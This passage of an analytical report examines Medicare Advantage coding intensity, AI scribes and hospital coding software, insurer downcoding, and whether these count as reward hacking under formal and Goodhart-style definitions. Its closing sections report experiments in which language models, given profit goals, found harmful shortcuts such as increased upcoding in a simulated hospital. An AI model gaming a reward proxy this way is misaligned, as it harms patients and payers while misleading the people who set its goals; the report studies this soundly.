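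A one-sided search can be hard to punish because evidence that an insurer avoided looking for errors does not establish which codes were wrong. To establish that, the government needs to compare the codes with the charts, which the insurer allegedly avoided doing.

A special master's recommendation ends a case only if the judge adopts it. *DOJ Gets Extension to Respond to Recommendation in UnitedHealth Risk Adjustment Case* (Kelly, 2025) reported that the Justice Department was expected to contest the recommendation and that the parties had proposed a July 2026 trial date if the case survived. In January 2026, Grassley's office still described the lawsuit as ongoing.

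Other insurers have settled. Cigna agreed to pay $172 million in 2023, and Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay a record $556 million in January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aetna's $117.7 million settlement followed in March. Part of it resolved a lawsuit by Mary Melette Thomas, a former Aetna coding auditor, who will receive about $2 million. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* adds that Aetna refused the integrity obligations the office considered appropriate, and that the office may therefore monitor the company by other means.

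The government has also pursued the companies that supply diagnoses. In June 2026, two health assessment companies and one of their founders agreed to pay $56.5 million over allegations that they gave false diagnoses to Medicare insurers (Law360, *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits*). In August, the primary care company Complete Health agreed to pay $14 million over three years of allegedly false codes (Parduhn, 2026, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*). In September, Independence Blue Cross, a Pennsylvania insurer, settled similar allegations for $22.5 million (Law360, *Independence Blue Cross Will Pay $22.5M To End FCA Case*).

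These five settlements from 2026 total about $767 million, or roughly 3.5 percent of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in that year. The comparison is imprecise because the settlements cover several earlier years and much of the coding behind the $22 billion may be legal. But the settlements would probably do little to deter an insurer that considered only the money.

In a lawsuit over a different payment system, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell on May 29, 2026, accused UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company of defrauding the state's Medicaid program of at least $100 million. The case concerns Senior Care Options, a plan for people 65 and over. Nurses assess members at home, and the state pays according to three levels of need. *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges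 that UnitedHealthcare moved members to the second level by reporting depression or anxiety in people who had no corresponding diagnosis or treatment.

The state also says that internal reviews in 2018 and 2019 showed UnitedHealthcare that many members at the highest level did not belong there. The company allegedly downgraded them without telling the state about the earlier overpayments or repaying them. The state blames a "growth at all costs" strategy that encouraged field nurses to make members look sicker. UnitedHealthcare calls the complaint "meritless" and says the state is wrong about the care these members need, according to Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Sues UnitedHealthcare Alleging Medicaid Fraud*.

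### The revised risk model

The most effective check so far has been to stop paying for the codes that plans inflate most. From 2024 to 2026, CMS phased in V28, a new version of its risk model, which removed more than 2,000 diagnosis codes from the payment calculation, according to Healthcare Dive. V28 also gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so a plan no longer earns more by describing a member's diabetes as severe. But Medicare also no longer pays extra through that weight for members whose diabetes does have costly complications.

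MedPAC estimates that coding intensity in 2024 would have been about 18 percent under the old model and 9 percent under the new one. The insurers that coded most heavily lost the most on average, but the results were uneven. Under the old model, three organizations had coding intensity just below 15 percent. Under the new one, theirs fell to 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent.

Insurers may learn to work around V28, because they still gain by finding whichever diagnoses raise payments. MedPAC saw coding intensity grow faster after CMS dropped an earlier group of codes in 2014, and its 2026 projection does not explicitly allow for a similar response to V28. Healthcare Dive reports that Scott Sarran, a doctor on the commission, said Medicare Advantage "creates irresistible incentives to play the game".

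### Audits and the dispute over extrapolation

CMS also audits plans after paying them. Auditors take a sample of members and check whether each diagnosis came from an eligible medical visit and whether the record supports it. For 2007, CMS audited 37 contracts and recovered $13.7 million, but only for the 7,437 members in the samples. It conducted no such audits for 2008, 2009 or 2010.

The amount an audit recovers depends mainly on whether CMS can extrapolate, meaning apply the sample's error rate to the plan's other members. Suppose auditors check 200 members of a 50,000-member plan and find an average overpayment of $500 per member. The plan returns $100,000 if it repays only the overpayments for those 200 members, and $25 million if CMS extrapolates to the whole plan.

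A 2023 CMS rule allowed extrapolation for 2018 and later years but rejected a correction called the fee-for-service adjuster. Insurers wanted the adjuster because traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported codes. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record an illness for 100 people, but only 90 have it, at a cost of $3,000 each. The average cost per code is $2,700, so CMS pays plans that amount for each code. A plan with the same 100 codes receives $270,000, which equals its patients' costs. If auditors delete the ten false codes, the plan receives only $243,000 for the same patients.

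The insurers' argument is therefore reasonable, but diagnoses that doctors fail to record move the prices in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example. The size of any fair correction therefore depends on both kinds of error.

Humana challenged the rule, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck it down. The court found that CMS had changed its reasons for rejecting the adjuster without properly explaining the change or giving insurers a fair chance to respond. It did not decide whether the adjuster is necessary. CMS has appealed, and MedPAC says the amount CMS can recover under the rule is uncertain.

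CMS is expanding the audits. In May 2025 it promised to audit every eligible contract, using larger samples, more coders and better technology. It had selected 58 contracts for 2018 and 355 for 2019. For 2019, CMS will sample only from the 10% of each contract's members whose risk scores it expects an audit to reduce most. This should find more errors per chart, but that group's error rate will probably be much higher than other members'.

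Federal auditors estimated in September 2026 that UnitedHealthcare had overbilled Medicare by at least $46.9 million in 2020 and 2021 (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*).

### Codes found only by chart review

CMS could also refuse to pay for a diagnosis that appears only in a chart review or health risk assessment. Insurers could still use both to improve care, but they would earn nothing extra unless a doctor or hospital also treated the condition. In 2016, MedPAC recommended this for assessments, and it says excluding chart reviews would be consistent with its approach.

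CMS took a smaller step in its audits for 2018, when it created a separate sample of members whose conditions all came from chart reviews alone. MedPAC estimates that 2 to 3 percent of Medicare Advantage members fit this description. CMS dropped the sample for 2019. Such audits can recover money paid for false codes, but not for true diagnoses that raise a plan's payment only because traditional Medicare would not have recorded them.

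A complete ban would also exclude some correct diagnoses that a doctor forgot to submit. MedPAC's proposal to use two years of diagnoses for everyone would reduce that loss, because a chronic condition recorded in either year would count. It would also capture more of the conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare record only in some years, which would narrow the coding gap before CMS applies any percentage cut.

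## AI scribes, hospital coding software and higher bills

Hospitals and doctors can also earn more by recording more about their patients. When a patient has private insurance, the insurer pays the higher bill and passes much of the cost on to employers and members through premiums. Insurers now accuse hospitals of using AI to make patients look sicker than they are, although some insurers run large programs to find diagnoses in their own Medicare members. Hospitals reply that their AI software corrects years of incomplete records.

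### From conversation to bill

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor should check before signing. A medical coder then turns the note and other records into the diagnosis and service codes on the insurance claim, often using software that suggests codes. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) explains that some newer programs can assign the codes without a coder. It also cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

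Doctors bill most office visits at one of four or five levels. Since 2021 the level has depended mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Suppose a man sees his doctor about knee arthritis, and she also checks his blood pressure and tells him to keep taking his pills. If she is in a hurry and writes only about the knee, her note may support the third level. An AI scribe's draft would include the blood pressure and the pills, and managing two chronic conditions can support the fourth. The care is the same either way, and the higher bill is correct because the doctor did the work. It would be upcoding if the draft turned a passing remark about blood pressure into treatment she never gave.

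A secondary diagnosis, a condition other than the main reason for a hospital stay, can move the patient into a diagnosis group with a higher payment. Medicare multiplies its base rates, about $7,277 in total, by the group's weight, so moving from a weight of 1.0 to 1.3 adds about $2,180. Software is good at finding such diagnoses because it can check every laboratory result in every chart. A single low hemoglobin reading may lead it to suggest anemia.

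The hospital or vendor can get higher-paying codes by adjusting the software. Suppose a program estimates how likely it is that a chart supports each possible diagnosis, and suggests only those above 90 percent. The hospital then lowers the threshold to 60 percent and gets 400 more suggestions, of which 300 are right. If all 400 are accepted and each adds $2,180, the hospital bills an extra $872,000, including $218,000 for diagnoses that the charts don't support. The person who signs off is supposed to reject the 100 wrong suggestions, but like an insurer's medical director, she may have little time and an answer already on the screen.

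Prompts to doctors can have a similar effect. Software that prompts doctors for the type of anemia whenever a note mentions anemia improves the record. If it prompts them only when the answer could raise the payment, bills will gradually rise even if every answer is true.

Vendors first sold scribes as a way to spare doctors paperwork, but now also advertise the extra revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", quotes the vendor Ambience saying that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". The article argues that as basic transcription becomes cheap or free, vendors will compete on how well their notes support higher codes. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that another vendor advertises a return of five dollars for each dollar spent on its coding software. These advertisements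 are evidence that hospitals want software that raises revenue, but they don't show that the extra codes are wrong.

### Do scribes raise visit levels?

Small changes in visit levels add up. If 12 percent of 100,000 visits move up one level and each move adds $10 to $40, billing rises by $120,000 to $480,000. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses the $10 to $40 range as an illustration.

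Trilliant Health, a research company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, studied insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. For new patients, the share rose by 12 to 20 points, and at one system it reached 80 percent.

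Much of this increase probably had causes other than scribes. The rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, in the middle of the period, and most scribes arrived near the end of it. The study has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and it doesn't identify which visits used one. Levels were also rising well beyond these six systems. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that the fourth level's share of visits in physician offices grew from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2023.

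Because hospitals face the same incentive, they can buy the same software, or set different software to raise revenue, without coordinating. This weakens the company's argument that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or unrelated health systems. But the company is right that a more complete note could raise visit levels even if every code were accurate.

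A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gives a better estimate because the researchers knew which doctors had a scribe and when they got it. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. It measured relative value units, the points Medicare assigns to each service to set its price. The two groups had followed similar trends before the first group adopted scribes.

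After adoption, physicians with a scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit than the comparison group. At the 2025 Medicare rate of about $32 per unit, that is $1.29 a visit, or $129,000 for 100,000 visits. This is about a quarter of the increase in the $40 example. Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year, and saw 0.8 more patients a week. For a physician with 20 visits a week, the higher billing per visit would explain less than half of the weekly gain. The rest would come mostly from seeing more patients, which is additional care.

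Insurers did not deny a larger share of these physicians' claims, which is mildly reassuring, though an insurer can pay an inflated claim without noticing. Holmgren and colleagues did not check the notes, so they can't say whether the higher billing per visit was accurate. Physicians also chose whether to adopt a scribe and when to use it, and those who expected to benefit may have adopted first. A program that UCSF set up with a private donation partly supported the study.

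Vendors and their customers report much larger gains. According to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), one health system earned $1,004 more per provider each month, or about $12,000 a year. Ambience advertises a gain of $13,000 a year per clinician. Both figures are roughly four times UCSF's. UCSF did not require physicians with scribes to see more patients or bill more, and vendors' case studies usually feature satisfied customers.

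Scribes also have benefits unrelated to billing. A study in JAMA covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom used a scribe (Pennic, 2026, *JAMA Study*). In the study, scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day and half an extra patient visit a week (RheumNow). Other research has found less burnout among doctors who use scribes. A health system might reasonably buy them for these reasons alone.

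None of these studies covers the period of widest use. At a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, both insurers and providers agreed that coding intensity had risen, especially in 2025. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios in *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) that there was not yet good data for that year. She expects a "hockey stick" increase.

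Hannah Neprash and Paige Nong are leading a national study at the University of Minnesota that could test this prediction. They plan to compare Medicare claims before and after health systems adopt scribes, and to separate the cost of more visits from the cost of coding visits at higher levels. The foundation of the National Institute for Health Care Management supports the study, which is due to finish in December 2026 (McDill, 2026).

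### Anemia after childbirth

Insurers' most detailed complaint is about hospital stays. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. They looked at payment groups that have simpler and more complex versions. In the 10 percent of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent.

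To check whether care had also changed, the researchers studied anemia caused by blood loss around childbirth. A serious case may need a blood transfusion, which shows up in insurance claims. They compared hospitals where the code had become at least 30 percent more common against the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
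| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Anemia codes tripled at the fast-growing hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. But those hospitals started with about half as many anemia codes as the others, so some of the growth may be catching up. In early 2025, the other hospitals gave about 13 transfusions for every 100 anemia codes. At that ratio, the fast-growing hospitals' 1.2 percent transfusion rate would correspond to anemia codes in about 9 percent of admissions. On this rough estimate, 5 points of their 8.3-point increase brought them up to that level, and about 3 points took them above it. The estimate assumes that the other hospitals code correctly, which nobody has checked.

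Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, whose members include hospital finance staff, objects to using transfusions as the test. Doctors treat many cases with iron, medicine or observation, he says in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis." RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* also questions the assumption behind the analysis. Both are right about individual patients, but it is harder to explain why so many of the additional cases were mild, unless the hospitals had previously left mild cases uncoded or had started to use a looser definition.

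An audit by one Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer provides more direct evidence. At a hospital system the study had identified as an extreme outlier, the share of maternity admissions with the anemia code rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The insurer reviewed cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent met established criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the system's maternity admissions in 2024 had a valid anemia code. If every code in 2022 was also valid, past undercoding would explain less than 2 percentage points of the 21-point increase.

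This looks like serious overcoding at one system, but the insurer chose an outlier and judged the charts itself. Wennberg and colleagues do not say how many charts there were or whether the obstetrician knew why the insurer had chosen them.

### Where the $2.3 billion comes from

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) says about $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. Outpatient care accounts for at least $1.67 billion of the total and inpatient care for about $663 million. The study by Wennberg and colleagues covers only inpatient care, so it doesn't support the larger outpatient figure.

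For inpatient care, the researchers calculated what insurers would have paid if the mix of simple and complex admissions had stayed as it was in 2022–2023, and attributed the difference from actual payments to coding. This method removes the effect of higher prices but treats any real increase in illness as a change in coding. They checked that assumption against the treatment patients received only for anemia in maternity care, which accounts for $22 million, or about 3 percent of the $663 million. The two figures may cover slightly different groups of hospitals. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* says the $22 million arose in one year, but the study says it built up over the whole period.

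The researchers didn't observe which hospitals used AI. They inferred the connection from surveys, vendors' press releases and the timing, which fits only loosely. More than 7 points of the 13-point rise in complex admissions at the fastest-growing hospitals had come by the end of 2023, but the researchers place the more significant use of AI in 2024 and 2025. Earlier studies that Wennberg and colleagues cite also found hospitals moving patients into better-paid groups in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019, before generative AI. AI may have made an old practice faster and cheaper, but the study doesn't show how much of the increase it caused.

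A second analysis, published in September 2026, estimated the additional cost to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers at $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). About 70 percent of it came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, according to a blog post on the analysis (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). The researchers looked at anemia after major bowel surgery, among other diagnoses. They noted that AI can easily detect this anemia because a single laboratory value can be enough to diagnose it. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

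*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes Razia Hashmi, the insurers' vice president of clinical affairs, who conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with technology was more likely. Hashmi asked why one hospital would diverge from another with similar patients. Such a difference is a good reason to audit the hospital, but it doesn't show which of the two is coding correctly.

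Other insurers share the concern. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a PwC survey in which nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising commercial costs in the coming year. The survey measures what insurers believe, and they have an interest in blaming hospitals when they raise premiums.

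### How to tell upcoding from better records

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the population is aging, chronic disease is spreading and simpler cases have moved to outpatient care, leaving the harder ones in the hospital. The association adds that hospitals audit their coding and that people still validate the codes. It also notes that the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024.

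The case-mix index can't show whether patients are sicker, because it averages the weights of the groups in which hospitals place them. If a hospital adds secondary diagnoses to its claims, the index rises even if its patients' health hasn't changed. Age, laboratory results, days in intensive care and deaths would be better evidence, since billing software has much less influence on them.

A blinded chart audit would be the most direct test. Independent doctors would read a random sample of charts from before and after a hospital adopted the software, including charts of patients without the disputed code. The billing codes and the hospital's name would be removed, and the doctors would decide which diagnoses each patient had. If many older charts show anemia that wasn't billed, the hospital used to undercode. If many recent codes have no support in the charts, it now overcodes. The outlier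 system's figures suggest that a hospital could easily have undercoded before and overcoded after.

Trilliant Health argues that AI scribes make office visits easier to audit because they create a digital record of every conversation. But GAO reports that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies have examined how accurate the tools are. If only the note survives, an auditor can check the code against it but can't confirm that the note accurately describes the visit.

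Claims data can help where charts are unavailable. Researchers could check whether patients with newly added diagnoses received any treatment or further tests for them. For anemia, treatment would include iron as well as transfusions. Researchers could also compare hospitals that adopted the same software at different times. If coding jumps at each hospital soon after it starts using the software, the software is a likely cause, since an aging population would affect all the hospitals gradually. Holmgren and colleagues used this approach for scribes at UCSF. Researchers would need the start dates to repeat it for hospital coding software, and hospitals and vendors could publish those at almost no cost.

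Hospitals could also report how many codes their software removes, which would reveal a one-sided search like the one Aetna allegedly made. If the software adds 1,000 codes and removes 20, either the hospital's coders almost never overcoded or the software doesn't check for overcoding. The case studies that Wennberg and colleagues list advertise gains such as $5.3 million or $11.3 million a year in net new revenue, which would give a hospital that wanted only accurate bills no particular reason to choose the product.

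### Downcoding

Some insurers respond by downcoding, which means paying for a lower level of care than the provider billed. The American Hospital Association says they often do this with automated rules and without reading the medical record. The provider can appeal, and the association says insurers often reverse the decision, though it doesn't give a rate.

Suppose a doctor bills a level-four visit for a sore throat. A rule that compares the level with the diagnosis will probably flag the bill as too high. But the patient may have dementia, and the doctor may have spent 40 minutes with him and his daughter. The rule can't distinguish that visit from an inflated one, because both claims have the same codes. Cigna's PxDx had a similar weakness, since Cigna's doctors saw the codes without the patient's record.

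Downcoding can also encourage the upcoding it is meant to stop. If the insurer's rule accepts a fourth-level visit when the claim lists a second chronic condition, the doctor's software can get the claim accepted by finding one. The insurer sees more claims with two conditions and tightens the rule, and the software then looks for a third. Even if neither company lies, each round makes the codes less useful to researchers, doctors and insurers for judging how sick patients are.

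Neprash calls this contest the "AI coding wars", according to HFMA, and thinks the explanation for higher coding is probably "somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending for the same care. Both sides can act sensibly and still waste money. In a hypothetical case, a medical group spends $100,000 on software that codes 12,000 visits one level higher, adding $40 to each bill. Its insurer buys downcoding software for $50,000 and pays for 6,000 of those visits at the lower level. The group appeals 2,000 of these decisions and wins 1,500. Each appeal costs each side $20.

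| | Insurer | Medical group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visit levels | −$480,000 | +$480,000 |
| Downcoding | +$240,000 | −$240,000 |
| Successful appeals | −$60,000 | +$60,000 |
| Software | −$50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Handling appeals | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Total | −$390,000 | +$160,000 |

Each company is better off with its software than without it, given what the other did. The insurer would have lost $480,000 without downcoding, and the medical group would have gained nothing without its coding program. But the insurer loses $230,000 more than the group gains, and the difference goes to software and appeals. No patient receives different care. If the insurer passes its loss on to its members, they pay $390,000 more in premiums, and some also owe more for visits billed at the higher level.

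AI should make each step cheaper, which could reduce the waste but could also increase the number of disputes, because software that writes appeals may make it worthwhile to contest even a $40 difference. Pearson told Axios that AI is putting the system's adversarial processes "on steroids", and that nobody has an incentive to use it to reduce friction. The insurers' trade group AHIP replied that health plans use AI responsibly to improve care and reduce costs.

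The potential savings are large. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year in the United States. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term but thinks the later savings will be worth it. Suhas Gondi, a physician who has written about AI and medical waste, doubts that such savings will automatically reach patients. He told Axios that where providers and insurers face little competition, efficiency mostly increases their profits.

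An insurer could avoid disputes over individual bills by cutting its rates for all providers when average coding rises, much as CMS cuts the risk scores of all Medicare Advantage plans. In the example, a cut of $4.80 per visit would recover the full $480,000. But like CMS's cut, it would also penalize those that had not raised their codes. The cheapest way for those clinics to recover the money would be to buy the software too.

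## Whether these cases are reward hacking

When a medical group buys coding software to raise its bills, the software does what the group wants, but the insurer's members lose money. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whose goal the software is judged against, and the formal definition doesn't specify whose to use. The same is true of systems that help insurers refuse care.

### The formal definition

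Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. In their terms, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which requests an insurer refuses. The proxy reward gives points for what the operator measures, and the true reward gives points for what matters. Let *P*(π) be the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and *T*(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

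*P*(π′) > *P*(π) and *T*(π′) < *T*(π).

In other words, a switch from π to π′ improves the measured score and makes the real outcome worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If it earns one point for the attic and one for the bedroom, it cannot raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms.

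That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 points on average. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time earns 0.4 points, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it cleans almost three times as many rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every random mixture of actions is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Insurers have much of this freedom, since they can move a threshold slightly or refuse a few more requests from one group of patients. Almost any number they choose to maximize is therefore hackable in principle. But Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It means that a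 harmful way to raise the number exists, and someone still has to show that the insurer used it.

### Whose reward is the true one

Suppose 100 patients each request a $16,000 nursing stay, and 90 of them need it. An insurer with a careful policy refuses only the 10 who don't need it, while an insurer with a strict policy also refuses 15 who do. The insurer's proxy is the money it avoids spending on nursing stays.

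| | Careful policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: nursing costs avoided | $160,000 | $400,000 |
| Patients' goal: needed stays covered | 90 | 75 |
| Insurer's net saving if each wrongful refusal later costs it $6,000 | $160,000 | $310,000 |
| Insurer's net saving if each wrongful refusal later costs it $20,000 | $160,000 | $100,000 |

If the true reward is the care that patients need, the switch to the strict policy is clearly reward hacking. If the true reward is the insurer's profit, the answer depends on how much each wrongful refusal later costs the insurer in home care, appeals and hospital readmissions. The break-even point is $16,000, the price of the stay. At $6,000 per wrongful refusal, profit rises along with the proxy, but at $20,000 profit falls while the proxy rises, which is reward hacking.

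Taxpayers may see no difference that year, because Medicare's payment to the plan is already fixed. By the taxpayers' standard, the switch isn't reward hacking either, because the definition requires the true reward to fall.

The mathematics doesn't determine which of these standards to use, but there is a good reason to use the patients' standard. A Medicare Advantage plan that refuses care Medicare covers isn't doing what the government pays it to do, regardless of what its managers wanted.

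### Three kinds of failure

Separating three kinds of failure makes the cases easier to compare. In a missed goal, the system scores well but doesn't do what its operator wanted, like the boat that circled the lagoon. In a conflict of interest, the system does what its operator wanted but harms other people. In gaming, employees or companies use the software to raise a number that someone else uses to judge or pay them.

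| System | Most likely kind of failure | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Conflict of interest, possibly with gaming by staff | Moderate: the target existed, but its effect on denials is in dispute |
| PxDx | Conflict of interest | High that Cigna sought savings, low on how many denials were wrong |
| CVS's models | Conflict of interest | High that CVS judged them by savings, but no evidence that they harmed patients |
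| WISeR | Gaming by contractors | Low: the payment formula invites it, but no one has audited uncontested refusals |
| Chart search | Gaming of Medicare's risk scores | High that it raises payments, though experts disagree about how much |
| AI scribes and hospital coding software | Gaming by some hospitals | Low for scribes, moderate for the hospital system with the most extreme anemia coding |

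nH Predict is the hardest to place because UnitedHealth's aim is in dispute. If managers wanted accurate plans for each patient, then coordinators who worked to end stays on the predicted day were gaming the target, and the company lost a useful forecast. If managers wanted shorter stays, the target did its job. The documents that a court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may settle this.

WISeR is the clearest case of a design that allows reward hacking. CMS wants contractors to stop only wasteful care, but its formula also rewards wrongful refusals that nobody contests, so the formula is a hackable proxy by CMS's own standard. It is unknown whether any contractor has exploited it.

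The kind of failure matters because a better target can fix a system that misses its goal but won't remove a conflict of interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this argument about companies that profit when people spend more time with an AI assistant. Correcting the assistant's behavior can improve its answers "while leaving the conflict intact", because the company still wants engagement and controls the assistant's design. Similarly, an insurer could retrain its approval model on perfect labels and still choose the approval threshold that saves it the most money.

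### Four Goodhart effects

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each. All four appear in the insurance and billing cases, and some are much easier to correct than others.

The regressional effect arises whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. PxDx similarly flagged tests by diagnosis code alone, though a mismatch between the test and the code can be a clerical mistake.

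The simplest model of this effect is *M* = *G* + ξ, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and ξ an error. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a measure 10 points above average implies a goal only 5 points above average, so the measure is still useful but overstates the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the relationship can reverse, so that among the highest scores a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal.

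The extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. nH Predict is probably an example, because the studies that found no harm from less care after a hospital stay mostly use data from before naviHealth tightened its target for coordinators. Ending a necessary stay at day 17 may do a lot of harm even if ending a wasteful one at day 20 does none. The evidence is incomplete because nobody has published patients' outcomes under the stricter target.

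In the causal effect, the proxy and the goal tend to rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers are often long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Hospital codes can fail in the same way. Patients with more secondary diagnoses usually need more care, but adding a code to the bill doesn't give the patient more care. The rise in anemia codes after childbirth is a likely example, although some of the new codes probably corrected earlier omissions.

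The adversarial effect requires someone who deliberately manipulates the proxy. The best example is UnitedHealth's guidance on diagnosing opioid dependence, as Senate staff described it, though the company says its coding follows Medicare's rules.

*Embedded Agency* considers the regressional effect the easiest to overcome, because statistics can correct for a known error. Cigna could measure how often each kind of mismatch is a clerical mistake, and stop denying the tests where such mistakes are common. Medicare can't rely on this for diagnosis codes, because insurers respond to each correction by looking for other codes that still pay.

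### Arguments over the label

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking in the usual way, as an agent discovering an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Most of the cases don't meet this definition. PxDx is a fixed list and nH Predict is a forecast, and there is no evidence that either discovered a trick by itself. The savings were also intended, since managers at Cigna and CVS planned them.

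Incentives that predate AI also explain a lot of this behavior. Hospitals were moving patients into higher-paying billing groups well before generative AI. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study by the economist Leemore Dafny, which found that hospitals responded to changes in Medicare's prices by recoding patients rather than treating more of them. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose sharply even for facilities where the company says it didn't use nH Predict.

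Calling these cases reward hacking could help the companies, because it makes them sound like engineering accidents, which are easier to admit than a manager's decision to put savings ahead of patients.

The formal definition, however, doesn't mention intent or require a machine that learns. It compares policies, and Skalse and colleagues describe optimization as any search that tends to move towards a higher proxy reward. They use the term "reward hacking" for machine learning, but one of their opening examples is about universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. CVS conducted a small search of this kind when it ran its model at two settings and compared the savings. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also suggests that the strong form of the law may apply to essentially any algorithm, "even without machine learning".

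The failure requires only pressure to optimize, a measurable proxy, and little feedback when the proxy goes wrong. Insurers have all three. Because few patients appeal, most wrongful denials count as savings. The effect on the patient is much the same whether a program or a committee did the optimizing.

The term "reward hacking" best fits cases where Medicare got results it didn't want, such as the ways insurers raised risk scores. It would also fit WISeR if audits found many wrongful refusals that nobody had contested. It fits Cigna's PxDx and CVS's models poorly because both companies largely got what they wanted. "Conflict of interest" is more accurate for those two and directs attention to the people who chose the target.

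### Whether software could find the exploit itself

The strongest objection to calling these cases reward hacking is that no program discovered a trick by itself, but that may change. In recent experiments, researchers gave language models commercial goals that conflicted with other people's interests, and some of the models found harmful shortcuts that nobody had suggested.

In the experiment closest to hospital billing, Wang and colleagues simulated a hospital in which care teams decide how to code patients, whom to accept, whom to delay and how much effort to make. A language model repeatedly edited the hospital's rules and some of the formulas for the teams' behavior, and the search kept the versions that scored best. When the score was profit, the rate of upcoding rose from 0.758 to 0.807, while the money increased by less than 1 percent. When the score combined funds with reputation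 and penalized harmful behavior, the search eliminated upcoding and halved the share of patients the hospital rejected, while keeping about 75 percent of the money.

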